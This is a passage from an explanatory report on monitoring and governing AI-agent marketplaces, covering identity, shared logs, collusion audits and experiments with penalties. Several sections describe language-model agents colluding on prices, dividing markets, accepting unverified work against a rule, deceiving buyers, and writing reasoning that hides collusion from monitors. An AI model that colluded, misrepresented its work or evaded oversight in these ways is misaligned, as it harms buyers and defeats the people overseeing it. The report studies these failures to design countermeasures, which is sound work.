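Advertisers can avoid these pages without anyone banning them. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising the 2023 study, notes that 59 per cent of spending went to open marketplaces, where anyone can buy, and that these carried more made-for-advertising pages than private ones, which admit only selected buyers. According to MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting*, the Media Rating Council has since added reporting for each site to its guidance on invalid traffic, partly because of such pages. A single view on one of these pages looks normal, and the problem is visible only when somebody examines the whole site. The freight agent's requests also look reasonable until somebody examines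 them together.

### One ad space, many bid requests

A publisher can offer one space through several supply-side platforms at once, and each may send its own request to the same buyer. This is lawful and often sensible, since more platforms may find more bidders. But the buyer may take the requests for several different spaces. Suppose a buyer bids on one request in ten, chosen at random. A space offered in one request then has a 10 per cent chance of a bid, while a space offered in six has a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of at least one. Publishers therefore gain by duplicating requests, but duplication makes the number of requests a worse guide to how much space is for sale.

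Each request carries a code, called a transaction identifier, that was meant to prevent this confusion. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab challenges Prebid transaction ID changes* explains that OpenRTB, the industry's protocol for bid requests, requires the code to be the same for everyone who receives a request for the same ad space. In August 2025 Prebid, the group behind the open-source software that many publishers use to offer their space, released a version that gave each supply-side platform a different code, so buyers could no longer match the duplicate requests.

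The Current quoted Anthony Katsur, who heads IAB Tech Lab, warning that the change "risks undermining the integrity and consistency of open technical standards". The Trade Desk, a large demand-side platform that owns The Current, also objected. Publishers, however, had a reason to welcome the change. A common code lets a buyer compare the prices for one space across platforms and lower its bid to the least that will win. Publishers complained that this reduced their income, according to PPC Land's *Publishers drive Prebid transaction ID changes amid yield protection concerns*. Both complaints are plausible, because a common code makes the market easier to understand and also moves money from sellers to buyers.

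Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. IAB Tech Lab maintains the protocol but could not make Prebid follow it. The Trade Desk announced that OpenAds, its own version of the auction software, would require common codes, according to AdExchanger's *The Trade Desk’s Auction Evolutions Bring High Drama To The Prebid Summit*. *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that Prebid then let publishers choose between common and separate codes. A publisher that profits from duplicates can still use separate codes, but it may lose buyers that insist on common ones.

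The operator of a freight marketplace could require all requests for the same load to carry the same load number. The agent described earlier sends each carrier 28 requests for one load, covering 14 days and two kinds of truck. The number would show the carrier that it could win only one job, so it could work out a single careful quote. The operator should expect some shippers to object, since carriers might also use the number to recognise an urgent load that has been waiting for days and charge more for it.

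### How this differs from policing an exchange

Advertising platforms act faster than financial exchanges and on less proof, but they also reveal less.

| | Futures exchanges | Advertising platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Full text, with examples of violations | Categories and policies, but not detection methods |
| Speed | Overnight alerts, then up to a year to investigate | Often within moments, with later credits |
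| Proof | Intent or recklessness for disruptive trading | A suspicious pattern, whatever the intent |
| Outside supervision | A regulator with legal powers | Voluntary accreditation with yearly audits |

The lower standard of proof is reasonable when the platform only declines to count a click. Suspensions under Google's unfair advantage policy follow a slower procedure that includes a warning. Supervision is a more serious weakness, because although independent accountants audit accredited companies each year and inspect their code, the Media Rating Council does not audit decisions about which ads to show. Much of the other outside pressure on Google comes from competition law, as in the US government's case over its advertising technology.

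Platforms have good reason to keep their bot detection methods secret, because a bot's owner could use them to avoid being caught. This does little harm to visitors, who still get the page, but it leaves publishers unable to contest the loss of their income. An agent marketplace should be careful about copying this secrecy. The operator of a freight marketplace can leave an agent's requests out of its statistics without telling anyone, and the shipper loses nothing, but if it discards the requests without notice, the shipper will wait for quotes that never come.

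Secrecy also makes it hard to know how often the filters are wrong. Google says there is no standard rate of invalid traffic. According to AdExchanger's *Google Doesn’t Expect Online Bot Traffic To Double By Mid-July* (2025), a Google spokesperson said that an advertiser buying 1,000 views through the company's demand-side platform would typically see a single-digit number flagged, perhaps three, and would not pay for them. Google expected that number to double after it changed its source of data, even without an increase in bots. ANA (2026) put the loss to invalid traffic among advertisers in its programme at 0.1 per cent of spending in the second quarter of 2026.

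All these figures count only what the filters flagged. If a filter flags three views in 1,000, one may have come from a real customer, and 20 views by bots may have gone unflagged. The council's standard tells measurers to limit both kinds of error when real and automated activity come from the same device, but an advertiser cannot work out either error rate from the number of flagged views.

An operator could publish error rates without revealing its methods. The council's auditors already test live systems by sending their own designed traffic through them. An agent marketplace could let an auditor run a few hundred agents, some genuinely shopping and some flooding carriers with requests, and then publish how many of each kind the filter misclassified.

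## Identity, shared records and monitoring proposed for agent marketplaces

An auditor's test agents can show how often a filter errs, but the operator also needs to know whose agent the filter has flagged. A futures exchange knows which firm is behind each order and can demand that firm's documents, whereas the operator of an agent marketplace may have only an account name and a stream of requests.

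Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that ordinary monitoring may fail on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, offers a more practical test, which is whether a site that distributes add-ons for agents can establish from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. A trading platform also has to know which agents work for the same principal, because fifty agents that each behave modestly can together flood the carriers.

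### Linking an agent to its principal

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes three tools for identifying agents and their properties. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to an existing legal identity, such as a person or a company. Certification provides assurance about an agent's behaviour or properties. An agent ID holds information about one running copy of an agent, including its certificates. Binding can help even if the person or company is not fully responsible for what the agent did, because the operator knows whom to ask about it.

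Without binding, a limit of 100 requests per agent in the freight marketplace would not stop a shipper that wanted 5,600 quotes, because it could run 56 copies of its agent. Copying can happen on a large scale. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

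An operator can know who an agent's principal is without knowing what the principal had authorised. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A useful record would therefore include the limit in force when the agent committed to the deal. If the agent passes work to other agents, the record should also show which of its permissions it passed on.

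Withdrawing an agent's permission is harder when it works across many platforms. Reid and colleagues, drawing on work by South and colleagues on agent identity, explain that without a central provider, nobody can reliably tell every platform that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months. A single marketplace avoids most of this problem because its operator can check one list before accepting each booking.

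### Logs that several firms can trust

Suppose a shipper's agent hires another firm's agent to find a truck, and the second agent floods carriers with requests. Each firm has a log of its own agent's actions, but neither log covers the whole chain. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign its own part of a shared log. A firm signs a record by adding a code made with its secret key, which lets other firms check where the record came from.

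*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) also proposes chaining the entries together. Each entry would contain a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who altered Monday's entry would break the link to Tuesday's. Chaining exposes later changes, but it doesn't stop a firm from writing a false entry, and a signature shows only that the firm stands by its record. The operator still has to compare both parties' records. If a carrier logged 28 requests and the agent's owner logged five, at least one record is wrong.

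### What payment and identity schemes record

Some of this infrastructure is already used for payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. According to Reid and colleagues, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase, and Visa and Stripe launched similar schemes in the same period.

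Payment records start too late to reveal most of the distortions described so far. If a shipper's agent asks for 5,600 quotes and books one truck, the record shows one ordinary purchase and omits the other 5,599 requests. It also doesn't show whether thousands of other agents run on the same model. Payment records would be more useful for settling a dispute over a purchase than for finding out why quotes have become unreliable.

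Web Bot Auth covers an earlier stage, where agents can use it to identify themselves in the requests they send to websites. But an agent's owner can leave out this identification if the site doesn't require it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes decentralised identifiers, which an agent's owner controls without relying on a central authority. The simplest kind comes directly from a cryptographic key and needs no registration, which suits an agent created for one short task. However, the owner of a banned agent could immediately bring it back under a new identifier.

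The same paper proposes that agents carry verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about their record. A marketplace might certify that an agent had completed 400 jobs, and a buyer elsewhere could check the signature. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace that issued the credential. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards are mature but that agents have no widely trusted issuer. They compare this with the web before Let's Encrypt, a free service whose automatic certificates helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. A freight operator could manage without a worldwide issuer by asking each firm for its company registration when it joins.

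### The Gradient Institute's framework

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote a framework for the Australian government in August 2026. It sorts deployments by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Freight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | A carrier's own pricing and dispatch agents |
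| Federated | Several organisations accept a shared framework | The framework binds them all | Shippers' and carriers' agents on one marketplace |
| Open | No central authority | Verification, or no trust at all | An agent that contacts carriers it finds on the web |

Most agent marketplaces belong to the federated tier. In this tier, Reid and colleagues separate the agreement, which contains the participants' promises, from the infrastructure, which includes message formats, identity checks and monitoring. For example, participants might promise in the agreement to request no more than 20 quotes per load, while the infrastructure might include a form that rejects the twenty-first request. The form makes the limit easier to enforce, but only for requests that pass through the platform.

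Sellers profit from collusion and have little reason to report it. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agreement should oblige firms to monitor their agents' messages and written reasoning and to share the results. In their example, several sellers' agents each conclude in their reasoning that undercutting doesn't pay, and the sellers must withdraw them. However, an agent's written reasoning is limited evidence of how it will act, since several models in Tran and Yu's experiments wrote about retaliation but never retaliated. Firms might also train their agents not to say such things, which Reid and colleagues warn would encourage subtler coordination.

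The second safeguard is population-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across all the agents on a platform. In the same example, the operator's software detects matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents involved. That would be too harsh in freight, where a rise in diesel prices can lead honest carriers to raise their prices on the same day.

Overuse of a shared resource is easier to measure. If 200 carriers can each prepare 50 careful quotes a day, their combined limit is 10,000, and two agents that each send 5,600 requests a day would exceed it. Reid and colleagues cite a simulation in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a renewable resource quickly, although sustainable use was possible. Voluntary restraint is unlikely to last, so the agreement can cap each firm's use, and the infrastructure can charge for requests or ration them.

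The framework's third concern is "destabilising dynamics", in which many agents react to the same signal at once. Suppose 10,000 households' agents watch two electricity suppliers and one cuts its price slightly. If all the agents switch to it within a second, that supplier may be unable to serve the households and may raise its price, which sends them all to the other supplier. Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, so that others have time to respond.

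If the operator gave each agent a random delay of up to 24 hours, about 417 would switch each hour, and the supplier could adjust its price while most were still waiting. Making every agent wait exactly a day would only postpone the rush by a day.

Reid and colleagues would support such delays with tiered circuit breakers, which first slow the agents involved and pause the whole market only if the problem grows. They do not prescribe particular controls or give thresholds for these steps, so an operator would have to work those out from its own records.

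### Google DeepMind's two proposals

Researchers at Google DeepMind have published two designs for agent markets. The designs share several authors but differ on how much of the market needs a central authority.

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes agents' markets as a "sandbox economy" whose boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. A crash in a highly permeable market could spread to ordinary businesses. No single actor controls the boundary, because it depends on the choices of everyone who connects to the market. Control of the proposed infrastructure is also dispersed, since owners control their agents' identifiers and many organisations can issue credentials. Regulators could still revoke credentials and might even ban dealings with unregistered agents.

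Three months later, Tomašev and colleagues proposed a market with a central directory. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need an entry linked to its verified legal owner before it could trade. Circuit breakers would start by raising charges or limiting requests for a few very active agents, and pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort.

The second proposal is meant to do much more than protect prices. Tomašev and colleagues worry that many limited agents could together acquire the abilities of artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do any task that people can. Some of their controls, such as separating the market from the open internet, would be excessive for a freight site. Others would transfer easily, such as their suggested fee on agents that add redundant material to a shared database, which is similar to charging for each unnecessary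 quote request.

They also propose that agents deposit a bond before taking on important tasks. An agent would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose a harmful tactic earns $500, and the overseer catches it one time in ten and cancels the gain. The bond would have to exceed $4,500 to make the tactic unprofitable. If the overseer also wrongly condemned one honest agent in 100, honest agents would lose an average of about $45 each. Bonds are even less suited to permitted behaviour, because a shipper looking for a cheap haul is not malicious and may not be negligent.

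A central directory makes it possible to exclude an agent or halt a market, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. A single marketplace is already mostly centralised, since its operator controls admission. The decentralised design matters more for agents that move between marketplaces and need to take their record with them.

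### Looking for matched prices

An operator could begin monitoring with a very simple statistic. If one carrier raises its price on a share *a* of days and another on a share *b*, and they act independently, then over *n* days

expected number of shared rises = *n* × *a* × *b*

If two carriers each raise prices on one day in ten and act independently, they should both raise prices on the same day about twice in 200 days. Only about one pair in 1,000 would do so eight or more times by chance, so a pair that does deserves a closer look.

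But the freight marketplace has 200 carriers and therefore 19,900 pairs. If all of them followed this pattern independently, about 20 innocent pairs would still reach eight by chance. Shared costs would cause many more to reach it. The operator can reduce these false alarms by counting only the price rises that diesel costs do not explain, and by comparing carriers on the same route with carriers that never compete.

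The statistic also misses prices that never change. Two carriers that always charge $1,200 for a haul costing $1,000 have no price rises to match. Counting matched moves is an easy way to decide where to look first, but a low count does not show that prices are competitive.

### An audit based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that works even if prices never change together. The auditor calculates how much more a seller could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. The shortfall is the seller's regret:

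regret = highest possible average of [(*p*′ − *c*) × *x*(*p*′) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)]

Here *p* is the price charged, *p*′ is its replacement, *c* is the seller's cost and *x*(*p*) is the chance of a sale at price *p* in that round. The auditor chooses the replacements that give the highest average over all rounds. Different prices may have different replacements, but the auditor must use the same replacement every time the seller charged a given price.

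In a freight version of an example from Hartline and colleagues, one carrier has a cost of $100 and the other $200. Each shipper's value for each carrier's service is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The shipper books the carrier whose service has the greater value above its price, or neither if each price is higher than the service's value to the shipper.

| | Competitive prices | Collusive prices |
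|---|---|---|
| Prices of the two carriers | $500 and $550 | $600 and $660 |
| First carrier's profit per shipper | $159.50 | $171.10 |
| First carrier's best possible profit | $159.50 | $177.33 |
| First carrier's regret | $0 | $6.23 |
| Second carrier's profit per shipper | $114.19 | $120.43 |
| Second carrier's best possible profit | $114.20 | $129.60 |
| Second carrier's regret | $0.01 | $9.17 |

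When the second carrier charges $660, the first has a 34.22 per cent chance of a sale at $600, which gives it an average profit of $171.10. At $521, its chance would rise to 42.12 per cent and its average profit to $177.33. Both carriers earn more at the collusive prices than at the competitive ones, but each could earn still more if it alone cut its price.

In a real market, a rival might respond to a seller's price cut with one of its own. The audit deliberately leaves out this response, so a seller cannot justify a high price by citing fear of a price war. The audit can also detect prices that are high because of a poor pricing rule. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), current law on collusion focuses on explicit agreements, so it covers neither problem.

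The auditor has to replace each price separately because a seller may set prices using what it knows about its customers. Hartline and colleagues consider a carrier that can recognise shippers who value both services at $500 or less. It charges them $300 and everyone else $660, the same as its rival. No single price for all shippers would have earned it more, so an auditor who tested only single prices would find nothing wrong. But replacing only the $660 price with $600 would have raised its profit.

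The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows how many shippers would have booked at a price the carrier didn't offer. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the seller to try every price occasionally and to record the probability of each price, the price it charged and the resulting sales. If a carrier charges $520 in 2 per cent of cases, the auditor counts each of those results 50 times to estimate what would have happened if the carrier had always charged $520.

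*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that sellers try every price. For untried prices, the auditor assumes the highest regret compatible with the data. A seller can therefore avoid prices it dislikes, but it may fail the audit if its records leave too much uncertainty about its regret.

A seller can also pass the audit by pretending its costs are higher than they are. In the example above, $600 would be the first carrier's best price if its cost were about $258 instead of $100. If the auditor knows only that the cost is between $80 and $150, it has to use the figure most favourable to the carrier, and the measured regret falls from $6.23 to $2.91. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers with high prices also passed once the auditor allowed costs far above the true ones.

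The problem is worse in freight, because the method assumes that a seller's cost stays fixed, while a carrier's cost changes with the position of its trucks. The operator would have to compare similar hauls, and a quiet route may not have enough of them. It would also have to check whether a carrier's regret comes from charging too much or too little, since charging too little is hardly a sign of collusion.

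The audit is more promising for a platform that supplies pricing software to its own sellers. Hartline and colleagues point out that if sellers enter their costs into such a tool and the tool logs them, the auditor could require prices that are competitive for those costs.

### Who could refuse, and what is already running

| Proposal | Data it needs | Who might refuse | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
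| Identity binding | The verified owner of each agent | Principals who want anonymity | Some card payments by agents |
| Signed shared logs | Each firm's record of its agents' actions | Firms that want to keep their methods secret | Technical methods exist, but no widely accepted shared system |
| Review of agents' reasoning | Private messages and reasoning | Sellers, and companies that provide agents | Depends on each firm's own logs |
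| Population-level monitoring | Orders, prices and requests | Other platforms, if the monitoring has to cover them | Financial exchanges |
| Regret audit | Prices, their probabilities, sales and likely costs | Sellers | Simulations |

An operator can make any of these measures a condition of entry, but participants may then move to a platform with fewer requirements. Population-level monitoring is the easiest to start with because an operator already has data on the orders, prices and requests on its own platform. The operator needs consent from others only to track agents on other platforms.

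Shared records can also cause the collusion they are supposed to reveal. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, alleging that the software let them share confidential information and align their rents. A log that showed every carrier its rivals' prices could similarly help carriers align their prices, especially since Keppo and colleagues found less collusion between agents with unequal access to price data. The operator should therefore share the full log only with its auditors and show each firm only its own part.

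Some checks need very little private data. An agent can use cryptographic methods to prove that its principal has enough money for a purchase without revealing the account balance. Firms can also share what they have learned without sharing their customers' records. Reid and colleagues report that 13 banks improved their fraud detection this way in a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank-messaging network. Freight platforms could tell one another what a flood of requests looks like without revealing who sent it.

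## Do interventions work on AI agents? The experiments so far

Exchanges, grid operators and advertising platforms developed their remedies for people and firms. An AI agent might ignore a warning that would worry a trader, or cut its price in response to a fine it was never told about. Researchers have begun to test in experiments how AI agents respond to remedies. Nearly all of this work concerns collusion or dishonest sellers, and all of it uses small artificial settings.

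### A market with enforced public rules

The most detailed test of enforcement dates from January 2026. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put two firms run by language models in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm could make two products, up to 100 units a round in total. One firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. For each product,

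price = 100 − (total output ÷ 2)

If each firm chooses its best output given the other's, it makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. The firms could not message each other, but they saw past outputs and prices and kept notes between rounds.

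Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. With no rule, the firms' instructions were simply to maximise long-run profit. With a written prohibition, the prompt also banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed. With enforced public rules, software penalised firms in these steps:

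1. After each round, a program checks for four signs: both firms changing output in the same direction, outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
2. If the evidence crosses fixed thresholds, the program opens a case.
3. A second program finds the response that the published rules allow, given the firm's current status. The usual sequence is a warning, a fine and then a suspension.
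4. This program applies the penalty, adds it to a permanent log and tells both firms.

Fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm could earn a lower fine by behaving better for two rounds. To deter collusion, the penalties had to satisfy

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from collusion

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and *S* is the expected loss from that penalty. Dividing the market adds $356 to a firm's profit each round. A 35 per cent fine on $1,800 is $630, so on its own it deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 56 per cent of the time. If the fine takes the whole profit, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

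Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded every run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
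| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average grade, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average grade, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The enforced rules lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written prohibition made almost no difference overall, though its effect varied by model. GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more when the prompt prohibited it, while Grok-4 Fast firms divided it less.

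The enforcement software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs passed without any of these. An operator that adopted such rules should therefore expect to keep fining firms, since publishing the penalties did not immediately deter most of them.

### What the fall in collusion leaves open

The experiment shows that agents change their behaviour under enforcement, but not that buyers paid less. The grades measure the same things the software penalised, specialisation and concentration, and firms received notices to "diversify across commodities". Profits were 16 per cent lower than with no rule, but fines account for some of the difference.

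Firms can divide a market without raising prices. In the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms do this with opposite products, they put 85 units of each on the market, and each product sells for $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.33. Their specialisation would still be graded as severe collusion.

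The researchers could calculate the competitive outcome exactly because they knew demand and every firm's costs, but a freight operator can only estimate these. A carrier with a depot in Leeds may take only Leeds loads because its trucks are nearby, and software that penalised specialisation might fine it. The experiment did not measure how often the rules would punish such harmless conduct. It also had only two firms, which could not leave, whereas a carrier that objects to a fine can move to another platform.

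The design of the comparison also favours enforcement in two ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues piloted several versions of the penalties before choosing one, but tested only one wording of the prohibition. Firms under enforced rules also received a status report and advice every round, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the fines and how much from the feedback.

### Warnings and fines in a pricing game

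Other researchers have tested remedies on prices directly. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the two-seller pricing game described earlier. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods, with the two sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues had written. These are the results for the instructions that led to higher prices:

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
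|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | $1.39 | 0 of 7 |

The warning told the agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and that lasting high prices might lead to penalties. Under the hidden penalty, a program deducted money from each seller's profit without any announcement, and it deducted more for larger and longer overcharges. Garra searched the agents' notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

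The penalty did not make high prices unprofitable. By Garra's formula, two sellers that both stayed at $1.73 would lose about $5 of their $31 profit per period. Sellers that coordinated perfectly would do best at about $1.65, keeping about $27 each, compared with $22 at the competitive price. The agents still lowered their prices to an average of $1.51. Perhaps the penalty made undercutting look better in their records, but with only seven runs, luck could also explain part of the fall.

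The third seller was a simple program that picked a random price close to $1.47 each period. Adding it lowered the competitive price to $1.39, and the other two sellers charged even less. Keppo and colleagues, however, found more collusion among three patient agents than between two. A likely reason is that Garra's extra seller ignored its rivals' prices, so it could not learn to keep prices high with them. Prices below the competitive level also may not be a success, because undercutting can bankrupt sellers.

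Garra's significance tests compare the two sets of instructions under each remedy, not the remedies with one another, so the gap between the warning and the penalty may be due to chance. Under the other instructions, prices averaged $1.40 without any remedy, so there was no collusion to reduce. The penalty also requires the operator to know the competitive price. The enforced rules in the Cournot market used only outputs and market shares, although theoretical estimates of the competitive outcome helped to set their thresholds.

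*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives less encouraging results from the same pricing game. It used a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 20 runs for each remedy. An instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and lowered the sellers' profits, so both buyers and sellers lost. This looks more like confusion than defiance. The larger GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. A notice that someone would monitor both behaviour and reasoning cut the price to $1.57. When another copy of the small model acted as a warden and imposed fines, the price fell only to $1.64. The fines were generally only a few per cent of profits.

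In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models and found that agents' stated reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reaches the same conclusion and proposes certifying agents before they trade, based on the prices they set in tests.

### Ending collusion that has already formed

The experiments described so far imposed their remedies from the start, but an operator will often discover collusion only after it has become a habit. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) studied that later stage, though its agents checked each other's work rather than trading in a market.

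Each agent tests a short computer program for faults and then decides whether to accept its partner's verdict on a different program. A rule forbids accepting without the partner's complete test record. That record is at least 2,000 characters long, and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent that obeys the rule must always reject. But agents earn points for judging correctly, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

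Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had colluded twice, saved their history, and then resumed play from that point with one thing changed. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models. The figures below show the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
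| Rewards stop, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New partner, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories erased, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The payoffs help explain why the penalty had only a weak effect. If both agents had done their own task correctly, mutual acceptance earned each of them 20 points. The penalty reduced this to 10, but mutual rejection earned nothing, so agents still gained by colluding and the penalty did not meet the deterrence condition given above. Adding an audit message that named the violation helped a great deal with GPT-6-Luna and much less with the other models.

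Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance when the rewards had stopped, because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When rewards continued, collusion often returned. With Gemini, it formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

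Erasing both agents' entire memories always ended the collusion, but erasing only one part rarely did. Cahyono separately erased past messages, private reflections and the reasons for earlier verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and erased part.

Fixing the cause also worked. After Cahyono lifted the limit on message length so that agents could send complete records, agents with a history of collusion accepted only 2 of 135 planted pieces of faulty work. This fix didn't require anyone to detect a violation first, because agents could now obey the rule and still judge correctly.

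These agents' original behaviour was excusable because they could not satisfy the rule without rejecting good work, whereas sellers that keep prices high do so simply because it is profitable. The behaviour also varied with the task. In a smaller trial where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases, a notice that rewards had stopped cut collusion to one episode in 25.

Cahyono also tried two market settings, but neither gave a usable test. In a pricing game, new sellers started near the highest price they thought customers would pay, so replacing a seller raised prices. In an auction, sellers with erased memories copied the last public price. Because new agents did not price competitively in either market, Cahyono could not tell whether high prices persisted through collusion or repetition. The results don't show whether replacing a carrier's pricing agent would lower freight prices.

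### Making sellers stake money on their claims

Dishonest sellers call for a different remedy from colluding ones. Their deception is already forbidden, but experiments on it show how well buying agents use a platform's protections. Karten and colleagues simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers. A single principal secretly controlled some of them and used them to pass off poor cars as good ones. Honest sellers had close to perfect ratings and deceptive sellers had about half that, but the buying agents did not use the ratings consistently.

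When nine of the 12 sellers were deceptive, they took between 10 and 17 per cent of revenue, depending on which AI model the buyers used. Honest sellers suffered too, because buyers made only about six bids a round, compared with ten when three sellers were deceptive. Making the buyers more sceptical reduced the deception but did not end it.

A seller who stakes a claim puts up money and loses it if the claim proves false. This gives the seller a reason to be honest without relying on the buyer's judgement. Suppose a carrier stakes $100 on collecting a load by nine o'clock. A carrier that is late once in 50 jobs loses $2 a job on average, while one that is late half the time loses $50. The unreliable carrier will probably stop making the claim, so the claim will again help buyers identify reliable carriers.

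Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested staked claims in an experimental online market with 250 participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They found that staking limited deceptive strategies. But the participants were people, so the experiment doesn't show how AI sellers would respond.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) applies the idea to sellers run by language models and works out what theory predicts. A high-quality sale is worth 4 each to the seller and the buyer, and a low-quality sale is worth 1 each. A seller with a limited budget earns 16 a round from four good items with staked claims, compared with 9 in a market where nobody can trust a claim. But if the stake comes out of the seller's production budget, the seller can make fewer good items and loses most of the advantage. A small carrier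 could have the same problem, so an operator might hold back part of the payment until delivery instead of demanding a deposit.

Staking works only for statements that someone can check later. Carriers that collude to charge $1,200 for a haul that costs $1,000 have made no false claim, so a stake wouldn't deter them. A stake also wouldn't stop a shipper's agent from sending 5,600 requests, unless the shipper had to promise something about them.

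### Telling, fining, replacing and redesigning

The evidence best supports the finding that rules with real penalties curb collusion more than a written prohibition does. In the Cournot experiment, the two approaches led to very different levels of market division across six pairings, and Garra's results point the same way for prices. An operator should therefore not assume that an instruction in a prompt or a line in its terms will stop agents from colluding. However, all the models in the Cournot experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may follow written rules more faithfully.

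Telling agents about rules and penalties helped in some cases. The written prohibition helped with Grok-4 Fast, and the audit message made the same penalty far more effective with GPT-6-Luna. The results are mixed on whether a penalty needs an explanation. Garra's agents lowered their prices without one, while Cahyono's mostly carried on as before. This may be because the penalties differed in size, or because Garra's agents had 300 periods to learn from them and Cahyono's had four episodes. Explaining a penalty takes little effort, so operators have good reason to do it even though it may not always be needed.

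Fines can also be too small to matter, as the warden's were. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried different penalty settings in their pilot runs, but their main results cover only the version they chose. Those results don't show how collusion changes with the size of a fine.

Almost all the evidence on replacing agents comes from the work-checking task. It gives operators a reason to keep monitoring a firm that says it has replaced its agent, but it doesn't show that high prices would return. Operators also can't erase the memory of an agent they don't own, and would find it hard to confirm that the owner had erased it.

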